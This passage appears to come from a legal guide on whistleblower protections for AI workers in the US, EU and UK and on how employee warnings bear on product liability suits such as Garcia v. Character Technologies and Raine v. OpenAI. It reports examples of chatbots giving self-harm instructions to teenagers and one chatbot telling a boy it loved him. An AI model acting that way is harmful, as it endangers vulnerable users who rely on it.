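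### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties (U.S. Senate, *S. 1792*, 2025). The bill would cover many more people than SB 53. Current and former employees in any job would qualify, as would independent contractors. The bill sets no minimum size for the company or the model, so it would also cover the homework chatbot tester.

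The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would protect people who report two kinds of problem. An *AI security vulnerability* is a security failure that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. An *AI violation* is a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The person reporting would need only a reasonable belief that the problem was of one of these kinds.

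Federal courts have long applied the danger test to government employees. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might occur and how serious it would be. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, had told The Washington Post that she had too few officers to patrol safely. She eventually got her job back. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak.

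Under that approach, a tester who had measured how often a model gives self-harm instructions would have a strong case, because the harm is serious, likely and already happening. A biologist could point to very serious harm, even if it were less likely. A researcher who believes only that AI will one day escape human control would find it harder to show that the danger is specific.

Under the bill, the AI violation is the company's failure to respond to the danger, so the danger alone is not enough. An employee who wrote to a regulator within hours of discovering a fault might have trouble showing that her employer had failed to act. She would be safer if she had first told a manager, or had evidence that the company already knew.

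The bill would protect reports to managers, to colleagues who can deal with the problem, to regulators and law enforcement agencies, and to any member or committee of Congress. It would also protect testimony and help with official investigations. It would not protect disclosures to the press, so an AI employee who made one, as Chambers did, would have to rely on another law.

The definition of AI could also cause disputes because it excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors and map apps. A company might argue that this exception covers an image generator inside a social media app or an office program. The employee could reply that she was reporting the image generator itself. Hers is probably the better reading, but Congress could settle the matter by stating it in the text.

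### How a federal claim would work

Under the bill, someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. The bill borrows the procedure Congress created for airline whistleblowers, which gives people 90 days to file. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, and the delay was not due to the employee's bad faith, the employee could sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

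The bill also allows up to six years to bring a court case, or three years from when the employee knew or should have known the relevant facts. But the employee could go to court only after complaining to the department, so these longer limits might not help someone who missed the 90-day deadline. Congress could avoid this problem by writing a longer deadline into the bill.

A successful claimant would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. The bill does not mention equity, so a senior AI researcher, whose lost shares may be worth far more than her salary, would have to argue that compensation should include them. No contract could waive these rights, and a company could not force her into arbitration before she sought relief.

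Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, supports the bill but argues that it should also cover a company's failure to follow its own safety procedures. Luskin's example is employees' concerns that OpenAI had rushed its testing of GPT-4o, released in 2024. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to follow their published frameworks, but breaking a state law would not be an AI violation under the federal bill, which counts only breaches of federal law. Luskin also notes that the bill would offer no awards to whistleblowers.

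The bill has support but has made little progress. Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, wrote to the chairman of the bill's Senate committee, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, *S. 1792*, a page on the bill tracker LegisLetter, still listed only one action, the bill's referral to that committee on the day Grassley introduced it. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the House's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) the same day, and it went to the House Committee on Education and Workforce.

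### The defense bill amendment

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, tried to speed up the process by proposing nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues called this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. They also credited the amendment with extending protection to contractors, although the 2025 bill already included independent contractors.

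Senators file far more amendments to the defense bill than they vote on. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists dozens, each "ordered to lie on the table", meaning the Senate could take it up later but had not agreed to do so.

The amendment apparently never got a vote. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the final text of the defense bill, negotiated from the version the committee had approved on 16 June, before the amendment was filed, and the version the House had passed on 22 July. If the full Senate had amended and passed its own bill, the negotiators would presumably have started from that instead of the committee's version.

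Similar protections could still have entered the final text through the House bill or the negotiations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a forestry act and a water resources act, so the negotiators were willing to add provisions that have little to do with defense. But the committee did not mention AI whistleblowers when it announced the text, so AI employees should not assume they have gained new federal rights.

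According to *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* (2026), a House subcommittee proposed a narrower measure, a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Defense Department, with provisions for "protected disclosures". The program could help people who find faults in military AI systems, but it would do little for an engineer who works on a consumer chatbot.

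### The Great American AI Act and later bills

The Great American AI Act, a wide-ranging bipartisan draft, has its own whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues say it shares some strengths of Grassley's bill, such as a reasonable-belief standard and protection for both internal and external reports, but they consider Grassley's the strongest proposal.

In July 2026, House members introduced part of the draft separately as the FRONTIER Act. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the act would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers. Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act or any other general law on frontier AI by early December.

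Audit and reporting duties would matter to employees even if the bill that created them had no whistleblower section. If federal law required a developer to publish accurate safety reports, an employee who knew that a report was false could point to a breach of federal law. Under Grassley's bill, that breach would be an AI violation, and she would not have to argue about how dangerous the model was. Without Grassley's bill or a similar law, she could lose her job for reporting even a clear violation.

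A federal law could also remove protection, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress replaced state AI laws with a national system that did not protect employees, covered employees in California could lose their right to warn about dangers even when no law has been broken.

### New York and other states

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is the closest state equivalent to SB 53. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. An early version of the bill would have protected employees from retaliation, but the final law does not.

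The omission matters less than it would elsewhere, because New York's general whistleblower law already protects workers, including many contractors, who report substantial and specific dangers. It also protects employees who report suspected violations of law, which would include breaches of the RAISE Act. A New York red-teamer may therefore be better protected than a covered employee in California, even though California's protections were written specifically for AI.

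Legislators in other states have also proposed protections. For example, a Michigan bill introduced in 2025 combined safety duties for large developers with protection for their employees. Employees outside California and New York should check for a recent state law before relying on the general rules.

### Three reports compared

The table shows which laws would protect three hypothetical employees of a large frontier developer if they reported a problem to a suitable government agency with good evidence. The first employee finds that an image generator makes sexualised pictures of minors, the second that a model gives expert help with a biological weapon, and the third that the company has falsely claimed to follow its safety framework. The first two columns assume that the employees work in California, and the third column assumes that they work in New York.

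| Report | SB 53, if she is a covered employee | California section 1102.5, for any employee | New York section 740 | Federal bill S. 1792, if Congress passed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image generator sexualises minors | No | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Model helps with a biological weapon | Yes, if the risk meets the threshold | Only if the company also broke a law | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Yes, if the company failed to respond properly |
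| False statement about the safety framework | Yes | Yes | Probably, once the RAISE Act is in force | Only if it also broke federal law or hid a serious danger |

The employee who reports the image generator can't use SB 53's protection for warnings of danger, because the images don't involve any of the kinds of incident the law lists, however many children they harm. She has a good claim under section 1102.5, since sexual images of minors can violate state and federal criminal law even when they are computer-generated. Possessing such images can be a crime, so she should describe her prompts and the results as evidence, and ask a lawyer before copying or sending any images.

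In California, the biologist's protection depends mostly on her job. If she assesses catastrophic risks, SB 53 protects her report to the attorney general. If she works on the company's medical products and came across the same answers by accident, she may not be a covered employee. She could then look for a related breach, such as a test that the company's framework required but nobody ran. Otherwise, she could take her results to a covered colleague, who could make a protected report but might decide not to.

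An employee who reports a false statement by her company has the simplest case in California, because she can compare the statement with the company's records. Suppose the company wrote that outside experts had tested a model before its release, and she has an email showing that the testing started two weeks after it. She does not have to be a covered employee or predict casualties. If the company convinced a court that it had made an honest and reasonable mistake, it would not have broken SB 53's ban on false statements, but she would still be protected as long as she had reasonable cause to believe that it had.

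## Reporting rights in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 sets common rules for reporting breaches in many areas of EU law. Since 2 August 2026, those rules have covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. A tester in Paris can start from a single procedure, whereas an American tester has to find a statute that fits her job, her report and the person she told. The United Kingdom left the EU before member states had to apply the Directive, and relies on its Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which protects warnings of danger even if nobody has broken a rule.

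### Who can report under the Directive

A directive sets out what member states' laws must achieve, so an employee sues under the law her own country passed to implement it. Countries may give more protection than the Directive requires, but not less.

The Directive covers anyone who learned of a breach through work, including self-employed contractors, shareholders, trainees, volunteers and the staff of subcontractors and suppliers. It also covers former workers and job applicants who learned of a breach during recruitment. A red-teamer who works for an outside testing firm could therefore report an AI developer and be protected, whereas California's SB 53 does not cover that person.

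The protection also covers people who help with a report, and colleagues or relatives whom the company could punish at work. If the tester's brother works for the same company, the company can't dismiss him to punish her for reporting.

The tester must reasonably believe both that her facts are true and that the Directive covers the breach. She can report a breach that is very likely to happen, or conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without plainly violating it. The Directive does not cover a danger that no EU law addresses, although national law may.

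### Deadlines, the press and the burden of proof

Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. Governments should encourage people to use it first when doing so is safe and likely to work, but the tester may go straight to a public authority. A company could not defend dismissing her by saying that she had not used its internal channel first.

Both the company and the authority normally have seven days to acknowledge a report. The company then has three months to tell the employee what it has done or plans to do, and why. The authority also has three months, or six in justified cases, and must later tell her the final outcome of any investigation. If she has written to the wrong authority, it must forward her report to the right one and tell her. The FTC, by contrast, can go years without replying. The deadlines only require a reply, so a company can meet them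 while its chatbot keeps giving dangerous answers.

She can go to the press with legal protection in two situations:

- **The authorities have not acted.** She reported to an authority, either directly or after trying the company, and nobody took appropriate action within the time allowed for feedback.
- **Waiting would be dangerous or pointless.** She reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. Alternatively, she reasonably believes that going to an authority would expose her to retaliation or be unlikely to work, for example because someone may destroy the evidence.

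Suppose an employee sends an authority her test results for a homework chatbot. If the authority does nothing for three months and gives no good reason for needing six, she can take the results to a newspaper. She might not have to wait if children are using the chatbot every day, but she would then depend on a court agreeing that the danger looked imminent or manifest.

If a company punishes an employee who reported a concern, she has to prove only that she made a protected report and suffered harm. The court then presumes retaliation, and the company must show that it had "duly justified grounds". In California, she would first have to prove that her report contributed to the decision to punish her.

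The Directive also overrides many contract terms of the kind that silence people in the United States. An employee can't sign away her rights under it, even in an arbitration agreement. The company can't successfully sue her for revealing confidential information, including trade secrets, if she reasonably believed she had to reveal it to expose a breach. She can still face prosecution if she committed a crime to get the information, such as hacking into a colleague's account. National rules on classified information also still apply, which could matter to someone reporting a military use of AI.

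### How the Directive came to cover AI

The Directive already covered some complaints about AI products, because it applies to areas of law that include product safety, consumer protection, privacy and network security. The homework company's false promise to parents could breach the EU's rules on unfair commercial practices, which the Directive also covers.

Article 87 of the AI Act extends the Directive to reports of breaches of the Act and to the people who make them. The article, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, is one sentence long and took effect with most of the Act on 2 August 2026.

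In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, part of a set of changes to EU digital laws that the Commission had proposed in November 2025. The Omnibus postponed the main duties for *high-risk* systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. It did not change Article 87 or its starting date. The delay still affects employees indirectly, because a company can't breach a duty that does not yet apply.

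The Digital Omnibus also expanded what employees can report. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban includes conditions on when the company offering the system is responsible. An engineer who finds that an image generator makes realistic nude images from photographs of people without their consent can report a suspected breach of the Act, even if the company's advertising contains no false promises.

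People who reported breaches of the AI Act before August 2026 are in a weaker position. According to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026), the Commission said that the Directive did not automatically protect them. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argues that it did, because the AI Act is a product safety law. That is uncertain because the AI Act is not among the laws named in the Directive's annex.

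### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces much of the AI Act, opened an online whistleblowing channel on 24 November 2025. AIWI, which advised on its policies, calls it the first in the world specifically for AI.

People with a professional connection to a company the AI Office supervises can report anonymously through the European Commission's AI Act Whistleblower Tool, in any official EU language, and can attach documents. According to AIWI, three dedicated staff members receive all the reports, and the AI Office needs a reporter's consent before it shares identifying details with third parties.

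Each reporter gets a secure inbox, where AI Office staff can ask follow-up questions without learning the reporter's identity. Pingen reports that the office aims to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within fourteen whether it can handle the case. It promises feedback within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. The fourteen-day answer is useful because people whose reports belong elsewhere find out within weeks.

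Employees can report on two groups of products. The first is *general-purpose models*, which can perform many tasks and which other companies often build on. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* lists what their developers must produce, including technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, reduce *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale risks to the public, and report serious incidents. A researcher who knows that her company skipped a required evaluation can report that without predicting more than 50 casualties, which SB 53's rule on dangers would require.

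The second group is finished products, but the AI Office supervises only some of them. It supervises most products whose maker, or another company in the same corporate group, also developed the underlying model, which would normally include ChatGPT. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms. The homework company licenses its model from another firm, so a national authority would supervise its chatbot, while the AI Office would supervise the underlying model.

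The homework company could also file its own complaint about its supplier. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* (2026) describes a separate channel for companies that build on someone else's model. A company must give its name to use this channel, and the supplier may later see the file. A small firm that depends on one supplier may prefer not to complain, which makes the anonymous tool for its employees more valuable.

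Until August 2026, the AI Office could do little with a report about a general-purpose model except raise it with the developer. It now has formal powers to investigate these models and enforce the rules, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Developers of models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, so whether there is a breach to report may depend on the model's release date.

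As of December 2026, no figures on the tool's use are publicly known. The Directive requires member states to send the Commission yearly statistics on reports to their own authorities, where these are available, but that duty does not cover reports to the AI Office. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether its three staff members receive more reports than they can handle or very few.

### The UK's protection for warnings of danger

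The UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act added whistleblower protection to the main employment statute. To be protected, a worker must reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest and that it tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or harm, including a crime, a breach of a legal obligation and a danger to anyone's health or safety.

The danger does not have to be illegal, and one person at risk is enough. The London tester could report the self-harm answers even if the company had made no promises to parents.

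A forecast of catastrophe is harder to bring under the statute, which covers a danger that has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), an appeal tribunal read "likely" as more probable than not. A researcher who thinks a new model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster might therefore fail the test, even though most people would want to hear her warning. She would be more likely to pass if she reported a danger that already exists, such as a missing safeguard that leaves the model's weights open to theft.

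The UK law also covers wrongdoing abroad and breaches of foreign law. Devin Kim's claim that xAI tried to avoid EU safety testing may not count under California's statute, but a London worker who reported something similar could rely on the UK law.

The law protects agency workers and some contractors, but not workers' relatives or most job applicants. It also voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure.

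### Where a London employee can take a report

A worker gets protection most easily by telling her employer. If another company is mainly responsible for the problem, she can tell that company instead. This would help when two companies build a product together, because the London tester could send her results straight to the firm that trained the model. Shane Jones did much the same when he wrote to OpenAI about DALL-E 3.

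Outside the company, she can go to a *prescribed person*, a regulator or other official whom the government has listed as a recipient for particular subjects. She must reasonably believe that her allegation is substantially true and that it falls within that person's subjects. The list is long, but none of its main regulators was set up to deal with advanced AI:

- **The Competition and Markets Authority** deals with harm to consumers. It suits a report about a false promise, and since 2025 it has been able to fine companies for breaking consumer law without going to court.
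- **Ofcom**, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act. Parliament wrote that law mainly for search engines and sites where users share content, so its duties may not fit every stand-alone chatbot.
- **The Information Commissioner** deals with personal data, such as private messages that a company used to train a model.
- **The Health and Safety Executive** can hear about dangers to the public from people's work. That sounds broad enough, but its inspectors deal with things like factories and building sites.
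- **Members of Parliament** can receive reports on any subject listed for the others. They can ask questions in public but can't order a company to do anything.

Many of the people who would need a better recipient for their reports work in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices. The obvious candidate is the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Its experts could understand a report about a dangerous model, but it is not a regulator and is not known to be on the list. Adding it would be a simple reform, though the institute would also need a way to pass reports to someone with the power to act, and companies that voluntarily give it access to their models might become more guarded.

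A worker can still go to the institute, the EU's AI Office or a newspaper, but she has to meet stricter conditions. She must reasonably believe that her allegation is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must usually have told her employer or a prescribed person first, unless she had good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. A tribunal must also find that it was reasonable to report to that recipient. It would probably consider a confidential report to an expert public body more reasonable than a post on X. The conditions are looser if the problem is exceptionally serious.

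Prescribed persons have no general duty under the Act to investigate or to reply by a deadline. Most must publish yearly figures on the reports they receive, whereas the AI Office is not known to have published any.

### The same fault in Paris and London

Suppose the homework chatbot company has offices in both cities. A tester in each office finds the self-harm answers and reports them to her manager, then to an outside authority. The company fires both testers.

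The Paris tester could write to the DGCCRF, France's consumer protection authority. If she doesn't know which authority to contact, the Defender of Rights, a public ombudsman, can direct her. French law goes further than the Directive by covering threats to the public interest, so she would have a claim even if the company had made no promise to parents. If the fault comes from the licensed model, she can also report it through the AI Office's tool. EU law protects that report as it would a report to a French authority, provided she reasonably suspects a breach of EU law.

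The London tester's best choice is probably the Competition and Markets Authority, because the company misled parents. She can also use the AI Office's tool, which AIWI says accepts reports from people outside the EU. But AIWI says the Directive's protection against retaliation depends on having a contract under EU law, so she would have to meet the UK's stricter conditions to be protected.

| | Paris | London |
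|---|---|---|
| Reply from the authority | Normally within three months | No general deadline |
| Proving why she was fired | The company must justify the dismissal | Her report must be the sole or main reason |
| Getting her job back | The dismissal is void, so she can return | A tribunal can order it, but the company can refuse and pay more |
| Money | Lost pay if she returns, or at least six months' pay if she does not | Compensation for her losses, with no upper limit |
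| Time to bring a claim | Usually a year | Traditionally three months |

The London tester could lose if the company was already cutting staff and her report was only a secondary reason for choosing her. If the company had demoted her instead of firing her, she would need to show only that the report materially influenced the decision. *Royal Mail v Jhuti* (2019) could help her if a manager invented an excuse for firing her. The UK Supreme Court held that the hidden reason counts, even if the person who made the final decision honestly believed the false one.

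Acting quickly matters more for the London employee. Parliament has legislated to extend the usual time limit for a tribunal claim from three months to six, but she should assume she has three months unless a lawyer confirms that the longer limit applies to her. If she applies within seven days of her dismissal and has a strong enough case, the tribunal can order the company to keep paying her until the hearing. The Paris tester can also ask a court for urgent measures.

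Because it has no upper limit, the London claim could be worth more to a senior researcher with valuable shares, whose losses can include equity as well as salary. The French remedy is probably better for a junior tester who mainly wants to return to work. Neither claim would fix the chatbot, so both testers would still need the authority that received their reports to act.

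## How an employee's warning affects a developer's liability

An employee who wins a retaliation claim against a developer may get her job back, but people harmed by the developer's product must sue separately. Her warning can be some of their best evidence, because it may show that the developer knew about a danger, or had a cheap way to fix it, before anyone got hurt.

### What a claimant has to prove

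In the United States, state law governs most lawsuits over injuries from products. Claimants usually rely on several legal theories at once, in case a court rejects one.

*Negligence* is a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the developer owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and so caused her injury. A company does not have to guard against a danger that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

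A *design defect* claim concerns the product more than the company's behaviour. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court set out two ways to prove one. The claimant can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. She can instead show that the design caused her injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Many other states require the claimant to prove that a reasonable safer design existed.

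In a *failure to warn* claim, the claimant argues that the company did not tell users about a danger it knew of, or could have known of given the science at the time. The claimant must also show that a warning would have made a difference.

Suppose a teenager seriously injures himself after the homework chatbot gives him instructions, and his parents sue. The table shows how they might use the tester's message reporting a one-in-twelve failure rate.

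| What the parents want to show | Where it matters | How the message could help |
|---|---|---|
| The harm was foreseeable | Negligence | The company's own tester had described this kind of answer |
| A safer design was feasible | Design defect and negligence | She suggested a filter that had worked in her tests |
| The company knew of the danger | Failure to warn | It had her results and told parents nothing |
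| The company consciously disregarded the danger | Punitive damages | A senior executive read the results and changed nothing |

The employee's message helps the parents much less in proving causation. The company could argue that the boy had planned to hurt himself before he opened the chatbot, so his conversation logs and medical records would matter more. The message must also concern the fault the parents are suing over, so a warning that the chatbot helps students cheat would not help them.

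### The same fault before and after a warning

Some judges compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank. Under the formula, a party is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, but the formula helps explain how a warning affects liability.

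The following numbers are invented. Each year, 2,400 long conversations with the homework chatbot turn to self-harm. One in every 1,000 dangerous answers leads to a serious injury, and each injury causes $10 million in harm. A filter that would stop nearly all the dangerous answers costs $400,000 a year. Before the tester's report, the company had tested only short conversations, in which the chatbot failed one time in 2,000.

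| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate the company knows about | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 12 |
| Dangerous answers it should expect each year | 1.2 | 200 |
| Serious injuries it should expect each year | 0.0012 | 0.2 |
| Expected harm each year | $12,000 | $2 million |
| Yearly cost of the filter | $400,000 | $400,000 |

The warning turns a filter that looked like a waste of money into one that costs a fifth as much as the harm it would prevent, although the chatbot has not changed.

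The company could still lose a case about an injury that happened before the warning. Teenagers often chat for hours, so the parents could argue that a reasonable developer would have tested long conversations. They could also bring a design defect claim, which depends less on what the company knew.

The company is entitled to a reasonable time to act after the warning. If it blocks teenagers within two days and installs the filter in three weeks, it can use the tester's message as evidence that its safety process works. It might also repeat her tests and find that she was wrong.

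Hindsight can make a warning look more important than it seemed at the time. A large developer may receive hundreds of warnings a month, and after an injury the claimant's lawyers will show the jury the one that predicted it. The developer's best defence is a record of how it ranked the warnings and why it dealt with others first.

### When ignoring a warning leads to punitive damages

Punitive damages punish the company, on top of the ordinary damages that compensate the claimant. To win them in California, a claimant needs "clear and convincing evidence" of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice can include despicable conduct in willful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. Merely failing to notice a danger does not meet this test.

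An officer, director or managing agent of the company must also have taken part in the misconduct or approved it. A managing agent is someone with real authority over company policy. If the tester's immediate manager deleted her message, the parents might win compensation but no punitive damages. They would have a much better case for punitive damages if the head of product had replied that the filter would reduce usage and the launch would go ahead without it.

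The best-known example is *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), in which a Ford Pinto caught fire after another car hit it from behind, severely burning a 13-year-old boy. Harley Copp, a former Ford engineer who had run its crash testing, testified that top managers had approved the car knowing that its fuel tank was vulnerable and that fixes were cheap. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million.

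The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful.

### How a warning gets into court

Claimants rarely have the company's internal messages when they sue. They get them through *discovery*, the stage before trial when each side can demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath. A court can quickly order a company to hand over documents. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to plan threats against her. Within about a week, a judge had told the company to give her lawyers his chat logs by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

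Companies often resist discovery by claiming that their systems are trade secrets. The law professor Sonia Katyal, in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, calls this one of the central obstacles to accountability and proposes whistleblower protection as part of the answer. A former employee can explain what an internal document means and who saw it. The company's lawyers can also question her, including about any mistakes in her tests or grudge against her manager.

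Rules of evidence may limit how a jury can use an employee's warning. In federal court, claimants can generally use an employee's statement about her own work against her employer. California's state courts are stricter and might admit a junior tester's email about a product's failure rate only to show that the company had been warned. Claimants would then need the tester's testimony or the test logs to prove that the rate was accurate.

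Attorney-client privilege does not protect the underlying facts, as the US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). The parents could ask what the tester had found, but not what she had told the company's lawyer. Copying a lawyer into an ordinary email does not make the email privileged.

Judges often issue protective orders, which restrict confidential documents to people working on the case. The parents' lawyers might then be able to read the tester's message but not show it to the FTC or to another injured family. Companies usually have to give stronger reasons to keep a document secret once someone has filed it as evidence.

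A settlement can keep the message out of public view altogether. This may suit a family that needs money and privacy, but other families then have to search for the same evidence from scratch.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app where users talk to chatbots that play characters. Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become attached to a chatbot that told him it loved him.

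On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando allowed most of the case to proceed. Character Technologies had argued that its chatbot was software and therefore not a product. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, Conway treated the app as a product where the alleged defect lay in its design and not in the ideas it expressed. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains her reasoning that the alleged design defects had made the harmful conversations possible.

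An employee's choice of words can matter because it affects whether a warning sounds like a complaint about content ("The chatbot says disturbing things") or describes the product's design ("The age check accepts any birth date and the self-harm filter stops working after fifty messages").

The company also relied on the First Amendment. AEI, a think tank, notes that courts have often dismissed injury claims against media and technology companies for targeting protected expression. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage, although she let the company assert its users' right to receive it. The free speech group FIRE calls her analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Other courts do not have to follow the ruling, because it was a preliminary decision by one trial judge.

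Garcia alleged that Google had earlier refused, for safety reasons, to release a chatbot built by the engineers who went on to found Character.AI. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss generally assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true, so she did not have to prove this at that stage. To prove it later in the case, she would have needed documents or witnesses from inside Google.

Conway also let Garcia pursue Google over its alleged part in developing the app. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, the judge found support for the theory that Google had "substantially participated" in integrating its models. Google said that the companies were entirely separate and that it had not created, designed or managed the app. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), law professor Eric Goldman warned that the facts about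 Google's role could look quite different once both sides had presented evidence.

No jury heard that evidence. In January 2026, Garcia and several other families agreed to settle with Character Technologies and Google on confidential terms.

### What Character.AI's bankruptcy leaves for claimants

Character.AI, once worth more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In early December, the company reported in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that a buyer had bid over $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval.

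A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. An injured person can file a claim in the bankruptcy, but the costs of the case and lenders with security over the company's assets are usually paid first. Suppose the assets sell for $32 million, $12 million goes to those costs and lenders, and the other creditors have valid claims for $100 million. Each of the other creditors would get 20 cents for every dollar owed.

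If former users' families collect only part of what they won from a bankrupt developer, the buyer may not owe them the rest, even if it keeps the chatbot running, because Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a court approve a sale free of many old claims. The families may collect no punitive damages, because in a liquidation those rank behind ordinary claims.

When a developer goes bankrupt, its insurance may still cover some injuries, and the automatic stay, which pauses lawsuits against the developer, does not usually protect other defendants such as Google. An employee's evidence that a richer partner knew about the fault could then matter more than evidence against the bankrupt developer. Claimants should also ask the court to have the developer's test records and messages preserved, since the staff who understood them may leave.

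### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the coordinated cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They say he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to rely on it as a confidant. Their claims include negligence, design defect and failure to warn, and they have also sued Sam Altman personally.

Insiders' accounts are central to the family's case in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*. The complaint alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of its GPT-4o model to beat a Google event and compressed months of planned safety testing into one week. When safety staff asked for more time for red-teaming, Altman allegedly overruled them. The complaint quotes an unnamed employee who said, "We basically failed at the process." It also cites William Saunders, a signer of the "Right to Warn" letter, who described safety work as "rushed and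 not very solid".

Much of this comes from press reports and public statements, which the family cannot simply read to a jury as proof. The Tech Justice Law Project, which is also involved in the litigation, says the family expects to submit evidence that OpenAI's safety team objected to the release.

OpenAI's public documents may be as useful as its former staff. The complaint compares several versions of the company's instructions for ChatGPT, which until May 2024 told it to refuse requests for self-harm content. The family says a new version told it to support distressed users and not "change or quit the conversation", and that a February 2025 revision removed self-harm from the list of prohibited content. That revision still prohibited ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm.

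The family argues that a safer design was feasible, because OpenAI had already used the old rule and still firmly refused requests for copyrighted material. OpenAI could answer that an abrupt refusal might leave a suicidal teenager feeling rejected. A jury would have to decide which design was safer overall, and internal tests comparing the two would be more useful than either side's intuition.

The complaint also cites test results that OpenAI published in August 2025. GPT-4o scored 100% on a self-harm test with single questions, but 73.5% with longer conversations. The family infers that OpenAI tested the model almost entirely with single questions before its release. The published scores do not prove this, but OpenAI's internal test plans could.

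OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its answer, the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown significant risk factors for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). In discovery, OpenAI asked for a list of people who attended Adam's memorial, along with videos and eulogies, according to Dataconomy. The family's lawyers called this "intentional harassment".

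TIME (2025) reports that the family's lawyers now accuse OpenAI of intentional misconduct instead of reckless indifference, which could increase the damages. California does not allow punitive damages in a family's own wrongful death claim. For those damages, the Raines need their *survival action*, a claim Adam could have brought if he had lived.

The complaint leaves room to add up to ten OpenAI employees as defendants if they took part in decisions to cut testing or overrule calls for delay. An employee who warned against a launch in writing would have good evidence that she does not belong in that group.

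In February 2026, a San Francisco court assigned twelve similar cases, including *Raine*, to one judge, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The claimants can now share experts and argue only once about the same internal documents. In August the judge approved a team of lawyers to lead for the claimants, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Four more people sued in October. No verdict in these cases is publicly known.

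### The Tumbler Ridge warning

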